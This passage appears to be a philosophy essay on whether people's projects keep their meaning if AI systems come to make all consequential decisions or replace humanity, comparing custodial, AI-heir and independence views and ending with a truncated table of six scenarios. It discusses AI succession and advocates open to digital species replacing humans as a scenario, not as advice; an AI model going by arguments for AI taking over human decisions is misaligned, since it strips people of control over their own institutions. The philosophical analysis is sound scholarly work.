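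Altshuler takes up Thomas Nagel's worry that if my own commitment can't make a project meaningful, it is unclear how somebody else's could. He answers that for Beauvoir, it is enough that others could take up the project, whether or not they do. Some will refuse, and some will continue it in ways its author would have hated. Because they are free to do this, she regards the risk of failure as part of what it is for a project to have meaning.

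This argument is much closer to the custodial view. If Beauvoir is right, the scientist loses nothing essential when free successors close her laboratory, because they had her work available to them and chose to do something else. The argument also explains what is wrong with the executor, which could not have refused. But it requires only that successors be free in Beauvoir's sense, so an AI system that was free in that sense could take up a project too.

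It is harder to say how much freedom later people would need. People sidelined by AI could still read an old article and write a reply to it. Altshuler's examples of traditions include stamp collecting and Cajun cooking, and sidelined people could continue these, change them beyond recognition or give them up. They could also cross the engineer's bridge, but they could not decide to widen it. Beauvoir's argument therefore shows no threat to projects that a person or a few friends can take up, but it shows a serious threat to constitutions, research programmes and health services, which need public decisions to continue.

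Even so, probably not every project is meant for someone else to take up. A nurse who sits up all night with a dying man has committed herself to something, but she isn't leaving a point of departure for anyone. Beauvoir's account is most convincing when the work is clearly unfinished or meant for others to use.

Altshuler relies on two different things, that our successors use what we leave them and that they freely continue it. He thinks our lives would lose their meaning if future humans had no continuity with our culture and no interest in or need for our projects. To people who fear that immigrants will replace their culture, he replies that cultures usually merge, and that we can create things for the newcomers to use. People sidelined by AI could certainly use what we made, and might take a lively interest in it. But they would have little need to carry on human projects themselves.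 For example, they would need the cure for cancer, but they would not need, or be able, to run the research that produced it.

### Finishing what humanity has begun

Later people can also determine whether a project succeeds. A mathematician may prove a lemma, a preliminary result, hoping that someone will use it to prove a famous conjecture. If someone does so eighty years later, her lemma will have been the first step of the proof, but if the conjecture is false, it may have been a dead end. Her success therefore depends on what happens after her death, but it is not obvious that a human must finish the proof. If an AI system completed it, that would show just as well that she had been on the right track.

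In "Unfinished Business" (2023), Jonathan Knutzen connects humanity more strongly with the completion of its tasks. He argues that certain further cultural developments would be good, and that extinction would be bad because it would prevent them. He has in mind collaborations with a definable goal, and science is his main example. Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* (*Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*), explains that such developments would be good because they would be "collectively meaningful". A shared history can have this value, as an individual life can, and it isn't just the sum of the meaning in everyone's lives.

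Knutzen's reasons for keeping humanity going last only until the task is complete. He thinks that making sure nobody goes hungry is not a reason to continue the human story, but that finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be. An AI system could presumably finish this work for us. But Knutzen writes that it would be meaningful "for humanity to make further progress in science". If AI systems found life on a distant planet and told us, we would learn the answer without having made the discovery ourselves.

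Masny accepts for the sake of argument that humanity's history can be meaningful as a life can. He uses Susan Wolf's account, on which people find meaning by caring about a worthwhile project and actively engaging in it, not just passively recognising its worth. He argues that Knutzen's reasons would then be less limited than Knutzen supposes. People can finish building the Sagrada Família, the church in Barcelona begun more than 140 years ago, but they can never finish making art or ensuring that others are treated with respect. He adds that if humanity had never begun any such project and had drifted along in "hazy passivity", it would still have a reason to begin one, and therefore a reason to survive.

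Masny also rejects Knutzen's idea that meaning depends on history in a way that welfare does not. Suppose humanity could complete science in either fifty years or five thousand, with billions of people equally engaged in the work either way. Masny thinks the two futures would be about equally meaningful, other things being equal, and that the length of time matters in practice only because science is slow.

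His comparison holds human engagement constant, but sidelining could change it. If AI systems completed science in fifty years while people looked on, humanity would gain knowledge and perhaps much welfare. On Wolf's account, applied to humanity, it would gain little collective meaning. Sidelined humanity would also have worse prospects than the passive humanity in Masny's example, because passive people may one day start something, which sidelined people could not do on any large scale.

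But people can be actively engaged in a project they don't control. A stonemason at the Sagrada Família works to other people's plans and may be as engaged as anyone on the site. If AI systems directed the laboratories but humans ran the experiments and cared about the results, the humans would seem to satisfy Wolf's conditions. Masny's argument therefore supports a demand that later humans take part, but the custodial view also requires that they have some say in what they take part in.

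A defender of the custodial view could answer that a whole species of stonemasons, with no architects among them, would be like a woman who spent her life on worthwhile tasks that others always chose for her. Her life would have meaning, but less than it could have had. That seems right, but it is a judgement about the species' history and does not by itself apply to the scientist's work today. For it to apply, she would have to regard her research as part of something humanity is doing, so that how humanity continues it matters to her. Many scientists do talk this way, though one who simply wanted fewer people to die of cancer would have no reason to see her work like that.

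### Dropping a project and losing it

Seana Shiffrin's comment on Scheffler's lectures, "Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?", addresses a related question, why some endings are worse than others. According to *Shiffrin, Seana Valentine* (2014), a set of unsigned reading notes on the comment, she doubts that we want everything we value to last, because some valuable things need to end and values themselves change. Seeing old values give way to new ones can be hard, but she doesn't think this is what would make us despair about doomsday. The trouble with doomsday, for her, is that valuable things would disappear "for no reason or for bad reasons".

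If the notes are accurate, her distinction explains how a project that successors drop can differ from one that merely stops. European universities gradually gave up teaching in Latin as scholars came to think their own languages would serve them better. A humanist who had spent his life improving his students' Latin could have understood their reasons and disputed them. A plague that killed everyone who knew Latin would also have ended the practice, but not for reasons he could dispute. He might have regretted both outcomes, but only the plague would have made his efforts seem futile.

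The distinction leaves open who must have the reasons. AI systems might close a laboratory for better reasons than any human committee could give. Seana Valentine Shiffrin also reports that she would find doomsday more troubling than a future in which a rational non-human species replaced us and appreciated what we valued and why. So, at least as the notes present her position, successors must respond to reasons but need not be human.

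The custodial view therefore needs a further premise, that the people who inherit a project should be able to act on their own reasons for changing it. In the choir example, the singers might give up the annual oratorio because they had grown tired of it, or the town council might close the hall because the roof was unsafe. Both are good reasons for the performances to end. But the singers would be using the musical judgement that the choirmaster spent years teaching them, so even in dropping his favourite piece they would continue something of his, which the council would not do, however wise its decision.

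This seems to be the best argument for the custodial view, because it shows what a founder might lose even when every decision is correct. It applies most strongly to projects that train people's judgement, such as schools, arts, sciences and democratic institutions. It has little force elsewhere. The inventor of a drug, for example, would hardly mind whether a person or a machine decided to withdraw it when a better treatment became available.

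### Work that helps to sideline one's successors

Some people contribute to this possibility by building the systems that could take over decisions or by persuading institutions to use them. Their work might be what Nyholm calls anti-meaningful, which is the opposite of meaningful and worse than meaningless. On a numerical scale where a meaningless activity scores zero, an anti-meaningful one would have a negative score.

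Nyholm argues that what we do now can become partly anti-meaningful because of its effects after our deaths. He thinks good intentions may make us good people but don't prevent this, because the meaning of an activity depends on how things actually turn out. He mentions the developers of powerful AI, whose technology might do good at first and cause devastating crises later. The harm may also come from many small contributions, each innocent on its own, as when millions of people drive to work. Sidelining could easily happen this way. A manager who lets an AI system allocate one hospital's beds disempowers people very little, but she may be contributing to a process that disempowers them much more.

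It is less clear that comfortable sidelining is the right kind of effect to count as anti-meaning. Nyholm's main examples are wars, climate change and AI disasters, in which later people suffer or die early. But he defines "irreparable harm" more widely, to include making later people's lives "bad in other highly significant ways". This could include the loss of all influence over public life, but only if that loss is a significant harm, which defenders of the existence view deny. So we can't use the idea of anti-meaning to settle the dispute between the two views.

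The absence of suffering doesn't settle the question in the developers' favour. Nyholm quotes Metz's example of a life that includes blowing up the Sphinx for fun. The act need not cause anyone pain, so if it is anti-meaningful, that is because it destroys something of great value. On the custodial view, a people's ability to decide what becomes of its inheritance is also valuable, and anyone who helps to end that ability permanently does something similar, though usually from a different motive.

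That verdict would often be too simple. An engineer whose systems cured a dozen diseases and also helped to sideline humanity would have done something very meaningful and something anti-meaningful, and Nyholm's account has no way of adding the two together. The clearest case is someone whose work defeats its own purpose. Suppose an official spends thirty years trying to strengthen local democracy by giving councils an AI adviser, which proves so reliable that they eventually stop deciding anything. Her citizens may be healthier and better housed than before, but she has helped to abolish the local democracy she was working for, and that counts against the meaning of her work if its meaning depends on its actual effects.

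### Power over the unborn

The most serious objection to the custodial view is that it seems to encourage the living to want power over people who don't exist yet. Scheffler invites this objection by comparing valuing to an attempt to control time. Wills and endowments already let the dead interfere a good deal in other people's lives. If our great-grandchildren are healthy and content, it seems presumptuous to complain that they aren't attending to our projects properly, since they don't exist in order to give our work a point.

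Scheffler's point that we depend on future people doesn't answer the objection, because depending on people gives us no claim on their services.

A better answer is that the objection confuses two wishes. Someone who wants her successors to keep her laboratory open wants power over them, but if she wants them to be able to decide its future, she wants them to have the power to close it. Parents who hope that their daughter will be free to choose a career are not choosing it for her. Beauvoir's argument depends on this kind of freedom, since people who could not refuse a project could not freely take it up. The custodial view would be objectionable if it required obedience, but obedience is closer to what the AI executor offers.

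On this answer, the complaint also applies to those who would accept permanent sidelining, because a generation that hands all consequential decisions to AI systems for good makes a choice that no later generation can reverse. Even if its motives are generous and its descendants are grateful, it exercises more power over them than the founder of any school or church has ever had.

This doesn't entitle the living to ignore the drawbacks of human control. Later people might not want the responsibility, and if human beings run the hospitals less well than AI systems would, some of them will die because their ancestors wanted them to be free to decide. Later people could fairly object that they had no say in that choice either. The custodial view explains why the scientist might want her great-grandchildren to run the hospitals themselves, but it doesn't show that she should want this if some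 of them would die as a result.

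## The view that AI systems sharing our values could be the successors

Defenders of the AI-heir view can accept that someone must take up what we leave and be free to change it, but they think non-human successors who share our values could do this. If the AI systems that ran the hospitals cared about patients as the scientist does, she might not need her great-grandchildren to run anything. They also avoid the worst consequence of the custodial view, since nobody would have to die of inferior medicine so that people could stay in charge.

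### The argument for artificial offspring

John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that building such successors could make our own lives more meaningful. By artificial offspring he means constructed beings that perceive the world and care about things much as we do, but without our frailty. His model is Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, who builds a daughter in one episode. They needn't be children in any ordinary sense, and could begin life as adults. The argument has three premises and two conclusions:

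1. The collective afterlife is an important source of meaning in our lives.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to sustain whatever gives our lives meaning.
3. So we have reason to pursue projects that make a collective afterlife more likely.
4. Creating artificial offspring is more likely to secure a collective afterlife of the right kind than having biological offspring is.
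5. So we have reason to pursue the creation of artificial offspring.

This reason concerns the meaning of present lives rather than the happiness of the offspring, and other considerations might outweigh it. Nobody now alive would have to meet the offspring. Danaher thinks it is enough if humanity commits itself to creating them and is likely to succeed.

Danaher takes the opening premise from Scheffler but changes it in two ways. First, he replaces the human beings in Scheffler's collective afterlife with "human-like beings" living in conditions roughly like ours. The infertility scenario distresses us even though we have no family tie to most of the people who would never be born. Danaher infers that we are counting on characteristics that past and future people share, and he thinks these are ways of thinking and valuing, not genes. Second, he holds that some collective afterlives are better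 than others, and that in the better ones valuable projects continue and improve, and are less easily lost.

Danaher finds it implausible that species membership matters. He may be right, but the infertility scenario doesn't establish this. It does suggest that the missing people needn't be our genetic relatives. But they are all human, and no other beings replace them, so we can't use the scenario to determine whether we would miss their humanity or only their way of life.

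Premise 4 depends mostly on the other change. Artificial offspring could have sharper minds than ours, never tire, and suffer less from distraction and weakness of will, so they might get further in science, art and morality. They could also leave the solar system before the Sun destroys the Earth, since they wouldn't need oxygen or water. Creating them would spare women the burdens of pregnancy, and spare the offspring genetic disease and perhaps pain.

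Danaher concedes that philosophers disagree about whether it matters that humanity's future is finite. He recommends hedging because he sees no downside to trying to make the future longer. Yet he later discusses some downsides himself, including wasted resources and the danger from robots smarter than us. His answer is to proceed carefully and let human and artificial offspring exist side by side. That is sensible, but it makes the artificial offspring a form of insurance against human extinction, and having that insurance wouldn't make us indifferent to whether humanity survives.

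### Biology, feeling and bodies

Danaher argues that artificial sentience is neither conceptually nor technologically impossible, though many people will doubt that a machine could feel anything. He points out that we never observe anyone else's experiences, even our own children's, but infer them from behaviour. If artificial offspring behaved as though they had feelings, he thinks we should worry no more about whether they really had them than about whether all future humans will be philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that act like us but experience nothing.

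We have more reason to doubt that AI systems are conscious than to doubt that other humans are. Other humans have the same kind of brain as we do and came about in the same way, so we have more than their behaviour to go on. Behaviour is also poor evidence when a system has learned to talk by imitating human writing, since it might talk about pain and delight whether or not it felt either. Behaviour alone won't narrow the gap between the two cases, though a better theory of consciousness might.

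Another objection comes from embodied cognition, the theory that our bodies shape how we think and what we value. Danaher answers that robots could have bodies and interact with the world much as we do. He adds that seeking knowledge, making art and relieving suffering don't seem to require a body that falls ill, and that people pursue them mainly after meeting their basic needs. If the offspring lacked some of our values, they might make up for it by succeeding in projects where we fail.

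This is convincing for astronomy but less so for medicine. The scientist was researching a cure for cancer to keep people alive, and artificial offspring would not get cancer. If they replaced us, they could finish her research, perhaps out of curiosity, but nobody would need the cure. A lot of art is about hunger, illness, sex and growing old, and it is hard to guess what it would mean to beings who had experienced none of them.

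Scheffler has argued more generally that many of our values make sense only for vulnerable creatures. Danaher points out that artificial offspring would still face accidents, violence and power failures. He then repeats the doomsday test with a next generation made up entirely of beings like Data, with hopes much like ours. In this version, a meteor or a computer virus will destroy them all thirty days after your death. He expects this to disturb us about as much as the original case, and concludes that we can be equally invested in artificial successors.

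Many readers would probably be disturbed by the destruction of the artificial generation. But in this case that generation is all that is left, so its destruction would end everything at once. Someone could be horrified by that and still have much preferred human successors. A better test would be to have people choose between human and artificial successors while both were available.

### Successors who recognise us

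In *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby asked how far we could get from "humanity" and still find a collective afterlife consoling. She asked this about human enhancement, but the question applies equally to AI.

She considers three conditions that successors might have to meet: recognising our existence, reasons, values and contributions; valuing similar things; and being human. She accepts the first two and rejects the third. She thinks Scheffler was wrong about why the collective afterlife matters. In her view, its importance has less to do with what is valuable than with coming to terms with death and seeing our lives as meaningful.

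If she is right about its importance, that would explain why recognition would matter. Scheffler observes that many people seem to think being "gone" means being forgotten. Successors who knew that we had lived and understood what we were trying to do would be some comfort to these people. If the successors also valued similar things, they could see why our efforts were worth making. They don't seem to need human DNA to understand us or to value similar things.

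AI systems that had read the scientist's notebooks might recognise her work better than our descendants would, since few people could say what their great-great-grandparents contributed to anything. But to recognise her reasons, a system would have to understand why she kept following up a disappointing result, not just store a record of her work.

Neither philosopher was writing about people who survive but no longer make the decisions. Such people could meet both of the conditions she accepts, by remembering the scientist and sharing her concern for health. These conditions therefore don't favour AI heirs over human survivors or settle which of them should make the decisions. Danaher's account does favour the AI systems, at least for large public projects, because AI would be continuing and improving them.

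But it is doubtful whether they would count as artificial offspring in Danaher's sense. In a note, he insists that such offspring should have abilities within the normal human range or slightly beyond it, because very different beings might no longer care about our projects. Systems that could run whole societies would probably be well outside that range. We can stipulate that they share our values anyway, but that assumes away his worry.

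### What the human survivors would add

AI systems could carry on all our projects equally well in two different futures. In one, human beings live on in comfort. In the other, the last human beings died peacefully centuries ago, having chosen not to have children. The AI-heir view seems to imply that our projects would have as much meaning in the second future as in the first.

Many people would take this as a reason to reject the view, but the result is less shocking than it sounds. The view's defenders can reply that it concerns the meaning of projects, and that people matter for their own sake, whether or not they contribute to our projects. A mathematician could consistently think that human extinction would be terrible and that her lemma would keep its meaning, as long as something went on to prove the theorem.

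AI heirs could make human survival unnecessary only for projects whose point lies wholly in their continuation or completion. Many other projects are meant to benefit people, who would still be needed even if AI heirs took over the work. A cancer researcher needs patients, and somebody who writes hymns probably wants a congregation.

Some definitions of "humanity" hide this difference. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, notes that Nick Bostrom has defined it as Earth-originating intelligent life, and that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count as human any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Under these definitions, AI systems could replace our species without humanity going extinct. Torres warns that two people who both want to prevent "human extinction" may therefore agree only superficially.

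Under the same definitions, AI systems could not sideline humanity, because their decisions would count as humanity's. An AI system's discovery of life elsewhere would likewise count as the progress by humanity that Knutzen wanted. But changing the meaning of "humanity" would not reassure a scientist who was wondering about her great-grandchildren.

AI systems that learned from our books would have inherited something from us, but this too leaves open whether they would be carrying on our projects or doing similar things of their own. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (2026) points out that when a later system preserves an earlier one's dispositions and records, we can't conclude from this alone that it continues the earlier one.

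### Recent arguments about AI succession

The idea that AI should succeed humanity has gained support in recent years, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). Some advocates explicitly oppose human suffering and destruction but are open to digital species eventually replacing us. Others go further, and the paper mentions Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion that would worship an AI godhead.

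*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down speakers' arguments about AI risk into their steps, found four speakers who argued that machines could carry life from Earth, and human legacy with it, into space. It also records the argument that spacecraft run by AI could carry human knowledge and DNA as a time capsule, so that something of humanity would last even if people on Earth did not. But a time capsule only stores things, so the scientist's notes could survive for a million years without anyone continuing her research.

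Five speakers made the different argument that superintelligent AI could save humanity from threats such as nuclear war and engineered pathogens. That is a reason to want AI to protect humanity, but it leaves open who would be in charge afterwards, and humans might be sidelined even if they were well protected.

Opponents of replacement often have in mind the utilitarian argument that if the resources that support one human could support many contented digital minds, it seems we ought to make way for them. *Eigenism* (2026) rejects this conclusion on the grounds that a vast, barely happy AI population would damage the social fabric. This objection doesn't affect the AI-heir view, which values AI systems for continuing our projects, regardless of their number or contentment. Torres objects to creating artificial descendants as a kind of "digital eugenics", a term borrowed from Max Tegmark.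 Even if creating them would be wrong, they might still be able to carry on our work.

### A personal relation to the future

Scheffler doubts that non-human persons would give us what he calls a personalized relation to the future, the sense that we would still have a place in it. He thinks we can get this from the survival of a community or nation as well as from people who knew us.

But the future can be alien even when it is full of humans. A villager from the twelfth century would be bewildered in modern Birmingham, and might find it easier to talk to an AI system that knew her dialect and prayers than to the people there. Scheffler also says that the wish for a personal relation to the future largely overlaps with the wish to preserve our values, because people who rely on a tradition are trying to create a future whose inhabitants share their commitments. If so, AI successors that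 shared our values would already give us part of that personal relation.

Scheffler thought a shared history would matter, and AI successors might have one with humanity. *Eigenism* proposes denying AI systems significant autonomy until society has assimilated them. Systems that had lived among people for generations before taking over would be less like strangers than a species that appeared from nowhere.

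Metz argues that what matters is our attachment to humanity. If so, AI systems' ability to do more with our contributions would do little to make them acceptable successors. Parents who love their daughter wouldn't exchange her for a healthier girl with the same interests. Danaher's argument is about qualities that humans and machines could share, but we are attached to particular people and groups. We could also become attached to AI systems, but we would still be attached to humanity.

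This is less of a problem if human beings survive. AI systems could carry on the work, and the survivors would give us people to be attached to and a social world in which to imagine ourselves. The view that AI systems could be our heirs is most attractive in this form, though it no longer treats the survivors as redundant.

### Sharing a value and serving it on instruction

Suppose an AI system looks after a botanical garden for three hundred years, either because the founders told it to or because it sees what is good about the garden. Visitors would notice no difference for a long time. Then the climate changes and half the collection dies. If the system shared the founders' love of plants, it might create a garden they had never imagined, for reasons they would have understood. But if it were only following instructions, it would have to guess what they would have wanted or look for someone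 to ask.

Much of what AI systems do is closer to service than to sharing our values. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) describes how designers can program an AI system to pursue certain outcomes. For example, an AI supervisor might maximise productivity while keeping employees satisfied. Chatbots also decline requests that conflict with their providers' built-in constraints. A system that refuses only because its provider forbids something is following instructions, even if its refusal looks like conscience. The paper reports general agreement that AI systems are not moral agents and can't be held morally accountable.

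If humanity survived but AI made the decisions, no human would have the authority to give new instructions. AI systems that only followed instructions would be carrying out the wishes of the dead, like the executor that has the choirmaster's anthems sung for ever. Nobody would be using their own judgement to shape the projects. The AI-heir view therefore needs systems that share our values.

Being trained by designers should not disqualify AI systems as successors, since human values often start with instruction too. A cellist whose mother made her practise may love music, and we would still consider that love her own. Danaher makes a similar point about the worry that people would treat artificial offspring as inferior servants, arguing that moral status should depend on what a being is like now, not on how it came to exist.

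If the systems really shared our values, they could also revise them. They might decide that the garden was no longer worth keeping. Danaher hopes that artificial offspring would preserve and fulfil our preferred projects, and imagines designing them to be less prone to weakness of will and distraction. But if the design also made them unable to give up those projects, they would seem more like servants than heirs. Anyone who wants AI heirs must accept some risk that they will drop what we care about, as human heirs sometimes do.

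The remaining doubt is whether an AI system could value anything. Valuing involves emotions on Scheffler's account, and Danaher addresses this by specifying that his model is Data with his "emotion chip" installed. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) argues that AI systems could never be fit to lead society, because without a central nervous system they can't feel, and without feeling they can't develop a meaningful ethics. This claim is too strong, because although the animals we are surest can feel have nervous systems, that doesn't show that nothing else could produce feeling.

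It would be just as rash to assume that AI systems will feel. Nobody doubts that human successors can care about what they inherit, even if some of them won't. With AI successors, the scientist would have to rely on a theory of consciousness that nobody yet has, and sidelined people could not regain control of the decisions if the theory proved wrong. The systems might run her laboratory brilliantly without caring about it, and then only people with no say in her research would value it.

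## The view that present meaning does not depend on successors

On the independence view, most of what people do now would keep its meaning even if nobody came after them. If so, the meaning of the scientist's work may not depend on successors at all, human or artificial, and she has much less reason to worry about who will make the decisions in two hundred years.

Few philosophers would claim that every project's meaning is independent of successors. Harry Frankfurt and Susan Wolf come close in their comments on Scheffler's lectures, published alongside the lectures in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). Both accept that losing the future would take something from us, but think he overstates how much.

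### Carrying on and being right to carry on

The claim that people who knew humanity was ending would go on valuing most of their activities is different from the claim that they would be right to. People might lose heart without good reason, or keep going out of habit after their work had become pointless. In terms of Scheffler's three dependency theses, the first claim is about attitudes, and the second is about value and justification.

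Frankfurt mainly defends the first claim. According to *Comments to Death and the Afterlife* (2014), a reader's notes on the book, he regards Scheffler's thesis as largely empirical, so evidence about how people react could overturn it. Scheffler already treats comfort and relief from pain as exceptions, and Frankfurt adds music and friendship. Altshuler reports that Frankfurt extends the exception to anything we value for its own sake. A painter, for example, might be delighted with a marvellous picture even if almost nobody would be around to see it. Frankfurt thinks that even the search for a cure could be worth doing for its own sake, and that losing the future might help people notice what is good about an activity apart from its results.

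That seems right about music but hard to believe about cancer research as most researchers understand it. A researcher who continued purely for love of the puzzle would be doing something worthwhile, but it would be a different project from her original one, even if she worked in the same laboratory.

Wolf defends the second claim. The notes describe her as cautious about predicting our reactions, though she admits that she can't entirely separate how we would react from how we should. She agrees that confidence in humanity's future plays an enormous part in how we understand what we do. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she expects the news of our extinction to disorient us at first, but sees no good reason why we should not eventually "snap out of it". We would still have time to "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other".

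She also points out that many artists and scholars hope only to contribute something small to their own generation. She doubts people in a dying world would be happy, but thinks their lives could still be meaningful. If she is right, the misery in P. D. James's novel is weak evidence for Scheffler's view, because miserable people can lead meaningful lives.

Altshuler isn't persuaded by Frankfurt. He argues that someone may think philosophy is worth doing for its own sake and still see no point in producing any more of it. He imagines Frankfurt on an island that will sink soon after his death, with a quill and a scroll, and doubts that Frankfurt would bother to write a reply to Scheffler. Altshuler also thinks an achievement is incomplete without an audience. Frankfurt could answer that he would have no contemporaries on the island, whereas the last generation would have plenty. Altshuler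 suggests that approval has to continue for some time, or we couldn't distinguish good work from a passing fad. This is a reason to want readers for a generation or two after our deaths, but not necessarily for longer.

If humanity survives but AI makes the decisions, much of this dispute no longer matters. A novelist would still have human readers for centuries, whether or not the meaning of her work depends on them.

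### Work for people now alive

The infertility scenario may even support the independence view. For decades, almost everyone in it would still have friends, colleagues and neighbours who needed help. The last few people alive would be lonely, but for lack of company, which people can have without future generations. Scheffler expects people in the scenario to despair, but the case as described does not require this.

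In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman asks how people ought to react to the news that humanity will end, and leaves open how they would react. In one example, an artist called Alice is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and the guests won't discuss it with anyone else. While she is working, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will still admire the sculpture as much as she expected. Timmerman thinks she would be wrong to conclude that it was worth any less, though he accepts that reasonable people disagree. If infertility doesn't reduce the sculpture's worth, a future in which AI makes the decisions can hardly reduce it either.

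But Timmerman chose a work with almost no connection to the future, so his example shows only that some projects don't depend on successors. To show that most don't, he points out that the most common jobs in every income bracket seem meant to benefit people who already exist. This is a good point about employment, but people often find more meaning in their children, their church or a political cause than in their job. He allows for this, though he doubts that most people have valuable projects aimed at the future.

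He also argues that people could take up new projects to make up for the ones they lost. A young cancer researcher in the infertile world could turn to fighting extreme poverty and, he claims rather optimistically, save hundreds of lives. He compares this to a family who spend years studying art before a trip to the Louvre, but the museum burns down the night before their visit. They go on bike tours and see the Eiffel Tower instead, and have a better holiday than the one they had planned.

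The family's holiday is a success, but their plan to see the Louvre still failed. Likewise, the researcher's life might be as valuable as before even though her research had lost most of its point. In the argument about new projects, Timmerman therefore defends the value of a whole life but concedes that some of its projects depend on the future. If AI made the decisions, the researcher wouldn't need a new project, because there would still be future patients. Her colleague who drafts principles for future citizens might need one, and could start by helping patients who are alive today.

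### A place in a continuing history

Scheffler can answer his critics with his tentative suggestion that even the value of reading, or of understanding physics, depends partly on the place of a human life in a continuing history. If so, Frankfurt can't assume that the things we value for their own sake would keep their value if humanity had no future. A conversation may be worth having for its own sake but need a shared language. Similarly, reading a novel might be good in itself and still depend on humanity having a future. We may not have noticed this because we have always taken that future for granted.

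This reply is coherent, but the evidence for it is thin. Most of the detail comes from James's novel, and Scheffler acknowledges that both her account and his are speculative. Her narrator describes a rise in suicides and an "almost universal negativism". But much of the novel's world has also collapsed into anarchy, and Britain has an authoritarian government. Scheffler finds it plausible that infertility would weaken social institutions too. Even so, a reader can't tell whether books have lost their appeal because the chain of generations is ending or because it is hard to enjoy a book while society falls apart.

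The narrator also attributes the exceptions to a lack of imagination or to extreme egotism. If we did the same, we could dismiss anyone who expected to carry on cheerfully, and no reaction would count against Scheffler's conjecture.

His critics are also guessing when they predict what people would do. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, a review of the book, warns that people who imagine such cases tend to flatter themselves without realising it. They may like to think that they would go on painting to the end, or that they care too much about humanity to paint. So the first claim remains undecided. The second is better supported, since we can judge that nursing a sick friend would be worthwhile in the last years of humanity without predicting anyone's mood.

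Even if Scheffler's reply succeeds against his critics, it may have little force when human beings survive. If AI made the decisions, the chain of generations would continue, so the meaning of reading a novel now would be under threat only if it depended on people directing their history as well as living through it. Scheffler does describe human life as a "thriving, ongoing enterprise", and the review argues that his reasoning requires a future in which at least some people value things and live accordingly. A future in which we were "fully pacified fodder" for hungry aliens would not be enough. Comfortable people with friends and interests would seem to qualify, even if they were rather pacified.

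The example of the aliens also raises a difficulty for the independence view. A bad future can spoil a project that an empty future wouldn't, so even if extinction would take little from present projects, sidelining could take more. The founder of a newspaper might accept that it would close when the last reader died, yet be appalled to learn that it would become a mouthpiece for a dictator. The independence view therefore applies to AI only if what happens to our successors wouldn't reflect badly on our work. This is doubtful for people whose work helps to sideline those successors, but it seems true of a scientist whose cure only makes them healthier.

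### Moral reasons to want humanity to continue

People who accept the independence view could still care a great deal whether humanity survives, as Cholbi (2015) explains in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*. He imagines people who lack the attitudes that Scheffler finds in our reaction to doomsday. They value only experiences, judge outcomes by adding up the good and the bad, and don't mind whether their values last or whether they have a personal relation to the future. Cholbi argues that these people would have moral reasons at least as strong as ours to want humanity to continue.

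People who hold this view could care about other people's experiences as well as their own. They might be horrified by what the last generation would go through, including grief, failed hopes and constant reminders of death. They might also want humanity to last because more good lives would make the world better.

Cholbi develops the point using the philosopher Galen Strawson's distinction between people who see their lives as stories and people he calls Episodic. Episodic people have little sense that their present self existed in the distant past or will exist in the distant future. An Episodic person has no life story for later generations to complete, but she can still hope that they will exist. By comparison, Cholbi finds it "strangely egoistic" to want later generations to exist so that they can complete one's own story.

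These moral reasons depend on how future people would live. If the environment were so damaged that their lives would be barely worth living, few of us would think it right to bring them into existence merely to keep our values going. Cholbi suggests we might see this as using them as a means to our own ends.

Cholbi separates the wish for humanity to continue from the attitudes Scheffler uses to explain it, so someone who rejected Scheffler's whole account of meaning could still work hard to prevent extinction. He doesn't try to show that present projects would keep their meaning without successors. The people he imagines working to prevent extinction might well welcome a future run by AI. They would have no objection to it if only experiences mattered and AI systems made people's lives longer and more pleasant. Anyone who thinks such a future would be unfair to our descendants needs an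 argument other than Cholbi's.

### What the successors could complain about

Suppose the scientist hears that AI will one day make all the decisions, and her research, her friends and her piano matter to her as much as ever. Her great-granddaughter will still live under laws she cannot change. If that is bad, it is bad for the great-granddaughter, whether or not it affects the meaning of anyone's work today. Women who campaigned for the vote objected to having no say in their own laws, not to a loss of meaning in their grandmothers' work.

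The scientist could deal with a loss of meaning in her own life by changing projects, but that would not help her great-granddaughter. She also can't give up her great-granddaughter's say in public life, though she might give up her own.

It is hard to say whether sidelining would *harm* the great-granddaughter. She might be healthier and happier than she would have been under human government, in which case she would be worse off only if having a say is itself part of a good life. What philosophers call the non-identity problem makes the question harder. If AI had never taken over, different couples would probably have met and had different children, so she might never have existed. That makes it hard for her to claim that she is worse off than she would otherwise have been.

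The great-granddaughter may have a better case that being sidelined *wrongs* her. If relatives appointed a guardian to manage a competent adult's money, she could object that it was her money and that nobody had asked her, even if the guardian made her rich. The great-granddaughter could make a similar objection to a generation that permanently handed over all public decisions. Defenders of the handover could reply that she never had these powers and that no individual is entitled to run a society. But she would be asking for a share in running it, which citizens of a democracy already have.

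The scientist could regret this even if she lost nothing by it. Timmerman argues that it can be fitting to lament an outcome that is bad for nobody, simply because the world will be less good than we had reason to expect. He imagines learning that intelligent life is about to emerge on another planet and flourish for hundreds of millions of years, and then learning that a black hole will destroy the planet first. No one has lost anything, but it would be callous not to care. If it is good for people to govern themselves, the scientist could also lament a future in which they no longer did. She could keep looking for her cure with as much enthusiasm as before and still vote against the handover.

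## Whether survival, continuation or human control makes the difference

The infertility scenario takes away future people, their power to decide, and any chance that someone will carry on our work, all at once. To separate these losses, we can treat each as a yes-or-no matter. Human beings survive or they don't. They make the consequential decisions or they don't. Somebody continues our projects or nobody does. That makes eight combinations, but two of them are impossible, because people who have died out can't decide anything. These six are left:

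- A: Humans decide, and they continue our projects.
- B: Humans decide, and they drop our projects.
- C: AI decides and continues our projects, while humans live in comfort.
- D: AI decides and drops our projects, while humans live in comfort.
- E: No humans remain, and AI continues our projects.
- F: No humans remain, and nobody continues our projects.

People in A and B are as comfortable as people in C and D, so comfort can't explain any difference between the two pairs. Scheffler's argument in effect compares A with F.

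### The four views on the six cases

On Danaher's account, a life has more meaning the more conditions of value it satisfies. Projects seem similar, so the table allows for partial losses of meaning.

| Case | Existence view | Custodial view | AI-heir view | Independence view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: humans decide and continue | No loss | No loss | No loss | No loss |
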